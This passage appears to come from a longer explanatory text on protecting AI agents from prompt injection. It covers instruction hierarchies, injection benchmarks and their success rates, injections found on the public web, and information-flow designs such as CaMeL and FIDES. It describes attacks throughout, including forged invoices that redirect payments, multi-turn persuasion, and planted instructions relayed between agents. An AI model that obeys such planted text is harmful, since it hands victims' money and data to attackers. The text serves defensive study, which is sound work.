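Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't solve problems such as agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's answers, and it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. But Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records that Meta's diagram labels the overlap between any two properties "Safe", which is a much stronger claim than the one in Meta's text. A developer who remembered only the diagram might leave out the other limits.

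The rule also depends on correctly deciding which inputs to trust. In one version of the email assistant, Meta treats messages from close friends as safe to read. An attacker who had taken over a friend's account could then send messages to an assistant that has access to the whole inbox and can send email. Labels recording where each piece of data came from could distinguish sources more finely, but they wouldn't show that someone else was using the friend's account.

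A spending cap is closer to a pressure trip, because it blocks excessive payments whether someone has attacked the agent, misinformed it or programmed it badly. But it doesn't stop anyone from stealing emails, so an agent with access to both money and private data also needs a limit that protects the data.

### A stopped pump and a half-finished transaction

When a trip stops a pump, no more liquid flows into the vessel, and the plant can often stay in that state while engineers look for the fault. But some processes are safe only under continuous control, as the IEC notes in its definition of a safe state. Designers must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas to the same flare at once.

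Knight Capital had no such safe state, because when it stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions whose value kept changing with the market.

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave a similar problem on a smaller scale. It may have paid for a non-refundable hotel but not yet booked the flight. Or it may have paid an invoice without recording the payment, so an agent that later resumes the task from the records may pay again.

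Databases avoid half-finished work with transactions, groups of changes that the database either makes in full or cancels in full. This is much harder for an agent that deals with a bank, a hotel and an airline, because no single system can cancel everything. A developer can reduce the problem by having the agent gather and check information first, then make reservations that it can cancel, and leave irreversible payments until last. Giving each payment a reference that the bank will accept only once prevents a restarted agent from paying twice.

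For the supplier's invoice, the safe state is probably to hold the payment and tell someone, since the worst likely result is a late fee or an annoyed supplier. But holding a company's payroll or a hospital's order for medicine could do serious harm, so developers have to define a safe state for each kind of action, as the IEC requires for each safety function.

The IEC also requires designers to specify how often a safety system may shut the plant down unnecessarily. This matters even more for an agent, because outsiders can trigger its safe state deliberately. If any email about new bank details freezes a payment, someone could send one in the name of every supplier and stop the company from paying any of them. The disruption would be smaller if the agent held only payments to the new account and kept paying suppliers whose existing details the company had recently confirmed. A person should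 release the hold after checking with the supplier independently.

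## Deciding which inputs may give orders

A spending cap limits the loss when an agent obeys the wrong party, but it would be better if the agent didn't obey that party at all. For that, it needs a rule about whose instructions count. Pilots have such a rule for when two conflicting orders arrive at once. Regulators settled it after a collision in which each crew had obeyed a different source.

### The Überlingen collision

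On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Lake Constance. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes how one controller in Zurich was handling the whole area, moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the telephones and the visual warning of converging aircraft. A German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call Zurich but couldn't get through.

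Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the controller. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest point. At high altitude it warns the crew when that moment is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", which despite the name is an order to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

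The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS ordered them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew descended. In the Russian cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order and added that the other aircraft was ahead and to their right, when it was coming from the left. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

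Both orders were genuine, and both sources were entitled to give them. The crews were trained differently. The Russian aircraft's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. DHL's manual followed FAA guidance, which clearly told crews to obey the advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean the controller came first. DW reported that even after the accident, European officials insisted that international rules required pilots to follow TCAS, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to weigh both sources and decide for themselves.

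The same thing had nearly happened in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS order to climb, while the crew of the other aircraft followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft missed each other, but the evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

Three months after Überlingen, the German investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO did so in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators also wanted to ban manoeuvres in the opposite direction to an advisory.

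TCAS doesn't always have better information than the controller, because the altitudes that other aircraft transmit to it can be wrong. But it issues an advisory only when normal separation has already failed, it has coordinated with the other aircraft, and there is no time for discussion. The main benefit of the rule is that both crews know in advance which order to follow.

Pilots can apply the rule because they can easily tell a person on the radio from an instrument in the cockpit. A language model has a much harder time telling its sources apart.

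### One sequence of tokens

The user's request, the developer's instructions and everything the agent has read reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program around the model inserts markers showing where each message starts and what role it has, so *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) goes slightly too far in saying that nothing inside the sequence marks one stretch as the developer's standing orders. But the markers are also tokens, and although the model has learned in training to give them weight, nothing forces it to do so every time.

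Database programmers had a similar problem and found a much better solution. Suppose a web form asks for a supplier's name, and a program pastes the answer into a database command. Someone who types part of a command instead of a name may get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a gap where the name should go, the database works out what the command means, and the program supplies the name separately. Whatever the name contains, the database can only look it up, because the command is already fixed.

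A language model has no such gap, because it interprets an email it is asked to summarise by the same process it uses to interpret its instructions. Developers can put the email inside quotation marks or a labelled block, which helps, but the model still has to treat the marked text as content and not as instructions.

In guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google's Chrome team concludes that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" because models are probabilistic. The guidance concerns WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. A site can mark results as untrusted when they include outside content, such as customer reviews, but these marks, like MCP's annotations, are only as reliable as the site that applies them.

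Completely separating instructions from data would also make agents less useful, because users often want them to follow instructions in a document. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow the project's file of coding rules. Databases don't have this problem because they never need to follow instructions in stored data such as a supplier's name.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

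Since a model has no fixed boundary between instructions and other text, its developers train it to behave as if there were one. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by the role of the message that contains it: system, then developer, then user, then tool. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from the company that builds a product on the model. If that company tells a model acting as a maths tutor not to give away answers, the model should refuse a student who asks for one.

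OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one way to train a model to follow more trusted messages over less trusted ones when they conflict. Each exercise is a short conversation in which a more trusted message sets a constraint, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a less trusted message is written to get the model to break it. The model writes the next message and gets a reward if a small program finds that it kept to the constraint.

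OpenAI deliberately made the constraints easy because it couldn't tell whether a model that failed a hard one had ranked the messages wrongly or was just unable to do the task. A program grades the answers because a second model acting as judge would make mistakes. OpenAI also designed the exercises so that no single shortcut, such as refusing everything, would score well on all of them.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. The trained model also did better on two tests with instructions planted in tool outputs, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the exercises. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, and the science and mathematics scores held up, but the model's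 win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

Ranking inputs isn't enough to stop an agent from following instructions planted in a tool output. OpenAI's article says that a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one, but many planted instructions don't conflict with any other instruction. If a manager asks an agent to pay this month's invoice, and hidden text in the attachment asks it to update the vendor file as well, the agent could do both, because the manager never said to leave the file alone. To prevent this, the rule has to give the attachment no authority, rather than the lowest rank.

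### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes that stricter position. Tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information. A user or developer can delegate authority to such a source, sometimes implicitly, as with the programmer's file of coding rules.

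The model has to judge what the user intended. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, it should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state prominently that it did. It should trust a file of agent instructions in the project's own folder more than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

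One of OpenAI's examples shows why delegation is risky. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that the instructions are now to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user did delegate authority to that page, OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that no IT department would normally ask for this and to check with the user before changing anything. In another example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search their email for social security numbers and forward them. The request has the user's authority because it is in the user's own message, so the model has to infer from the content that the user may not have written it.

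Anthropic has a similar rule for its Claude models but uses different terms. Claude takes instructions from "principals", meaning Anthropic, the business that deploys the model, and the user. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information rather than commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them. This is sensible because a supplier's request for payment by Friday is useful information, even though the supplier can't give the agent orders.

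Anthropic also distinguishes trusting a source's information from following its instructions. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites, but it should not treat instructions from either as commands.

The rule also applies to groups of agents. When one Claude agent directs others, it acts as their principal, but whatever they send back counts only as information, not as instructions. This protects the directing agent from a subordinate that has read a malicious page. Subordinates are less protected from the directing agent. If the directing agent reads the page and copies a planted instruction into a subordinate's task, the subordinate receives that instruction from its rightful principal.

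Both companies describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect its document, so finding out how often a model follows the rule requires testing it with attacks.

### Early tests

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, gave researchers a common way to run such attacks. It simulates an office agent's working environments, including a mailbox, a bank account and a travel site, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. In each test case, the agent works on an ordinary task, and one of its tools returns text containing a planted instruction. The software records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both scores are necessary because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything, which would make it useless. The attacks of the time achieved some,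 but not all, of their goals against the leading models.

Developers soon proposed defences that brought attack success rates close to zero in their own tests. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve of these in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop planted instructions, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules. The original tests had mostly used attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

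The models in both studies are now out of date, but the lesson about testing still applies. A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks mainly shows that the model resists that list. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies the adaptive approach to 14 models and isolates individual variables, which should make it easier to see why an attack works.

### One attempt and fifteen

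Newer models are harder to hijack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes test results from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The test, by the security company Gray Swan, contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and on-screen controls, according to *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026). A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was considerably higher.

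| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, this gives 3.0%, and for Opus 4.8 it gives 7.2%. The measured rates are lower, at 2.0% and 5.5%, probably because successes cluster in a few scenarios that are fairly easy to attack, while the rest are very hard. An attacker may need only a few attempts in a weak scenario, but may gain little from another 15 after failing 15 times in a hard one. This clustering also makes it unsafe to extrapolate from 15 attempts to 1,000.

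The relevant rate depends on the attack. If someone plants an instruction on a popular page and 10,000 agents read it once each, a rate of 0.2% means about 20 hijacked agents. A criminal who wants one company's money can email its agent every day, so that company should look at the rate for many attempts. Neither rate is an upper limit, because both are averages over Gray Swan's attacks, and a real attacker will use the best attack available.

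More recent results are consistent with this. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for planted instructions. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with nearly three indirect attacks in 100. Indirect attacks are the main concern for agents that read outside content. These percentages come from a different test, so they can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5.

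*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark the company knew of had breached. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells protection, but a successful attack is easier to confirm than the absence of one.

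### When no attack succeeds

Some tests end without a single success. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time when the model was working alone. After Anthropic switched on additional safeguards, which scan what the model reads and review risky actions before they run, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. (Safeguards of this kind do part of their work outside the model.)

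Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that limit is 2.3%. The safeguards may well be much better than that, but the test is too small to show it.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. The same rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison thinks that training against injection makes attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The statistical rule doesn't account for such an attacker either, because it only covers further attempts by the same sort of people who took part in the challenge.

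Persistence also helps attackers who can hold a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase, build up gradually or split a request into harmless-looking parts. The attacks' success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations against GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, and from 18.1% to 73.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it dropped from 64.9% to 30.9%.

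These attackers appear to have addressed the models as users, so the figures don't measure how well a model ignores instructions in a web page. They are more relevant to an agent that corresponds with outsiders. Someone posing as a supplier, for example, can read an accounts agent's reply and try again with a more convincing story. A test that plants one instruction in one document doesn't cover such repeated attempts.

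### Planted instructions on the public web

To estimate how often agents meet such attacks, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. It looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and then had people review the results. This filtering was needed because most of the initial matches were harmless text from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

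Much of what remained was fairly harmless too. Some site owners had hidden jokes that told AI readers to change their tone, and others asked them to include useful context in summaries. Businesses tried to get AI assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some owners tried to keep agents away from their sites, including one who lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few passages were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and found little sign of the advanced techniques researchers had published.

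Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no total, so the figure shows growth but not how likely an agent is to encounter an injection on a given page. The scan could also undercount injections, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login, and a search for familiar phrases will miss unfamiliar ones.

The security company Forcepoint searched live websites and found some more ambitious attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). One page gave full details of a PayPal payment, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make it. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

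For now, then, most agents that browse the web will rarely meet a competent attack. That is less reassuring when an agent has access to money, because someone may write an attack specifically for that agent and email it, and scans of public pages would not find it.

### Pages that give no orders

The instruction hierarchy has the same gap as Meta's Rule of Two, because a false statement can mislead an agent without giving it any orders. If a forged email states that the supplier has changed banks, the hierarchy doesn't help, since the only order, to pay the supplier, came from the user. An attacker who knows that an agent ignores commands in emails can often rephrase them as statements.

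## Tracking untrusted data through an agent's actions

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data, recording how much the system trusts the data's source. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the label, and the software around the model checks the labels before the agent acts. The software can therefore stop a payment to a new account number that came from a forged email, even if the email gives the agent no instructions.

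### Biba's integrity model

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, published rules for keeping unreliable data away from important data. Military computers already had rules for secrecy, which prevented a program with a low clearance from reading secret files. Biba ranked programs and data by integrity instead. (The word is broader here than in aviation, and means how far one can rely on something.)

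In the strict version of the model, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity. A high-integrity payment program couldn't read emails from strangers, and a program that did read them couldn't edit the vendor file. In a looser version, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read. A payment program that opened a stranger's email could no longer make payments.

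Almost all business data comes from outside, so a company that applied either version without exceptions could do very little. Later systems therefore include endorsement, an approved step that raises the label on a piece of data. For example, a clerk endorses a new supplier's bank details by checking them and entering them in the vendor file.

Most designs for agents use two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted. A value that depends on any untrusted value is untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these designs, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as its content. For example, a forged account number does harm only when it determines where money goes.

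### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains the design and gives a short example, in which an agent looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

The first model, called the privileged model, writes the whole plan using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The plan is a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends the message. The model writes it before the agent reads anything from the channel, so no message there can add a step.

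An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the item the program needs in a fixed format, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without passing it to the first model. A planted instruction to forward every file might fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything.

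Separating the models doesn't stop someone from posting a false address for Bob. The plan would be correct, but the message would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. If the policy for sending messages requires a trusted recipient, it denies this call because the address came from the channel.

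It denies the call even if the address is Bob's, because the label records only where the address came from. The user could get the message sent by typing Bob's address into the request, or the company could keep a staff directory that its policy treats as trusted.

The labels for readers can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent is answering Alex's emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to Alex too. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply that draws on both:

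{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco on its own.

A plan can contain branches, such as paying an invoice if two account numbers match and holding it otherwise. Untrusted data may decide which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker can push the agent into an existing branch but can't add a new one.

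### FIDES and hidden variables

CaMeL fixes its plan before the agent reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model work one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or to a quarantined model, without reading its contents.

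The planning model may also read a variable's contents. The model's whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block any later action that needs a trusted context, much as in the looser version of Biba's model.

As a middle course, the planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether any of three emails requests a meeting. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, and a policy may allow such an answer to influence an important action. Limiting the answer's size works less well for data such as account numbers. A ten-digit account number can carry about 33 bits, which is too little for a paragraph of instructions but enough to specify a forger's account, so a strict format doesn't make the number safe to use.

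### The invoice, value by value

Suppose a manager asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from a named supplier. A sensible plan is to find the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the account, amount and invoice number, look up the supplier's account in the vendor file, and compare the two accounts. If they match, the agent pays the account on file. If they differ, it holds the payment and tells the manager.

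| Value | Source | Label | Role in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Manager's request | Trusted | Selects the entry in the vendor file |
| Account on file | Vendor file | Trusted, if only authorized staff can edit the file | Recipient |
| Account on the invoice | Email attachment | Untrusted | Only for comparison |
| Amount | Email attachment | Untrusted | Needs an approved step |
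| Invoice number | Email attachment | Untrusted | Payment reference, if the policy allows it |
| Whether the accounts match | Invoice and vendor file | Untrusted | Chooses between paying and holding |
| Hidden text about editing the vendor file | Email attachment | Untrusted | None, because the planning model never reads it |

With this plan, the new account number never reaches the payment tool. If the privileged model had written a worse plan that took the recipient from the invoice, the policy would deny the payment when the tool was called. A suitable rule, from Nikolaou and colleagues, is that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source.

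That rule also blocks honest invoices, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The company has to decide what will release a blocked payment. If the company has a purchase order in its own records, the agent can check that the invoice matches it and then pay the order's amount, which is trusted. Otherwise the manager can confirm the amount.

Before the agent can use the new account number, someone at the company has to confirm the change with the supplier independently and enter the number in the vendor file. The next time the agent runs, it reads the number from the vendor file with a trusted label. The endorsement should cover only the account number, because if the manager endorsed the entire email, the hidden request to edit the vendor file would become trusted too.

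### Attacks stopped and tasks left undone

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent. FIDES stopped every attack when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could still open a variable and follow any instructions in it.

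Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent, without hidden variables, also stopped every attack. But once the agent read an untrusted email, its whole context became untrusted and the agent could do very little. The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Environment | Unprotected agent | Labels and policies only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
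| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, the completion rate fell from about 82% without protection to 41% with labels and policies alone, and hidden variables raised it to 52%. Some of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

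Other tasks fail by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment that follows.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on the same 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. For 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better on these. The policies blocked the plan in at least 17 cases, all of them false alarms because there were no attacks.

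### Fewer requests for approval

These designs may look worse than they are when compared with an unprotected agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that developers rarely let an agent take important actions unsupervised. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, asks its user to approve any tool call that does more than read. An agent that tracks labels on its data needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

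Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many tasks each agent completed without human approval, and how many approvals it needed across all the tasks it completed. They also built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives its planning model the policies and the label of the model's own context, so the model can look for a way to complete the task without violating a policy. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

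| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policies only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then has to notice anything wrong in the email before the agent starts, because the agent won't ask again about individual items. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person asked to approve an attacker's action would always refuse.

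### Instructions that pass between agents

Many companies now have one agent hand out work to several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

In one demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The coordinator gets the records from a database agent, has them summarised, and tells a notification agent to send the summary. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the records as untrusted and follow their plans correctly. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

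Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool has this weakness. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One contains instructions, which the interpreter rejects if they depend on any tool output. The other contains data and its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't see the data.

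The tests covered five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without any protection, the success rate varied widely by model, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5.

This test therefore shows little benefit for the newest models. But its attacks are old and fixed, and GPT-5.5 did much worse in Gray Swan's harder test. A model's resistance depends on how clever the attack is, while a label stays the same however the attack is worded.

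CaMeL also reduces task completion less as models improve. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. These figures reflect only the separation of plan and data, because Peters-Gill and colleagues configured no policies on labels. A company that added a rule about payment recipients would probably see fewer tasks completed.

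### Stricter rules and earlier checks

*CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) takes a simpler approach for small models that a company might run on its own machines. An agent may change or send something only if the user's request states everything that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient and the amount. The agent also commits to these actions before it reads any tool output. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked runs on AgentDojo.

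The manager's request to pay this month's invoice would break this rule because it doesn't state an amount. The manager would have to open the invoice and type the figure in, which is safer but leaves the agent with little to do.

Nakayama also measured token use. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent and 18% of what CaMeL used, which puts CaMeL at about 95,000. CapLite and CaMeL completed similar shares of tasks under attack, at 29.0% and 27.2%. Both figures are low mainly because the models are small. This affects CaMeL in particular because its privileged model has to write a working program, and with some of the small models, up to 68% of these programs failed to run.

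CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, and a program called a model checker looks for a sequence that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the plan. Checking first avoids using tokens on a plan that would fail at the last step. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies can't easily express because they examine one call at a time. A company could require an agent to get confirmation before it changes the vendor file.

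The check can't replace CaMeL's own check because it covered only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts available only once the plan is running, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

As of late 2026, no widely used agent product appears to use such a design by default. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream agent program, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern behind it. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan what Gemini reads, fixed rules about links, and a second agent that reviews proposed actions. Anthropic's Claude Duet relies on user approvals and a separate automated check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude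 Duet from going rogue* (2026). Neither company describes labeling individual values.

Microsoft has gone furthest, adding FIDES to its Agent Framework toolkit in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the feature adds work to every tool call, and that hiding untrusted text requires an extra call to a second model whenever the agent has to process that text. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has an experimental version, which covers only some tools.

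GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for automating work on software projects, applies a simpler form of Biba's strict rule. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of integrity. The highest is for code that a maintainer has merged into the project, followed by material from project members, outside contributors, unknown accounts and blocked users. The maintainer sets a minimum level, and the agent never sees anything below it. Maintainers can endorse a stranger's comment with a thumbs-up, but a thumbs-down overrides the endorsement.

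This filter controls what the agent may read, but doesn't track which actions each value affects. It suits an agent that only needs trusted material, such as one that updates a project's documentation, but not one that pays invoices, which has to read what suppliers send.

### Who writes the policies

All these guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. To connect a new server to Microsoft's labelling software, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Microsoft is also considering using MCP's annotations to infer labels, which would save work but rely on descriptions from the tool's own maker.

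Forgetting to label a tool is also dangerous, because the Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking developers whether these tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but agents would stop more often.

Models can't yet reliably write the rules. Nakayama tested three other defences in which the agent's own model writes its policy or a similar set of limits, and each let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models tested, most of which were small. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified writing specifications as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

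Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents in most settings still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most such figures as very weak, since each comes from only one or two studies.

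### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks don't fit these designs even with perfect policies. If a user asks an agent to do everything on today's to-do list, the agent can't plan its actions before reading the list. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

A coding agent has the same difficulty, since it can't decide which file to edit until it has seen which tests fail. CaMeL can handle this only if the privileged model writes a branch in advance for each possible result. FIDES and PRUDENTIA can read the data, but must then either accept an untrusted context or ask the user to endorse the data. In long, exploratory work, they could ask so often that users stop reading the requests.

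### False values in permitted fields

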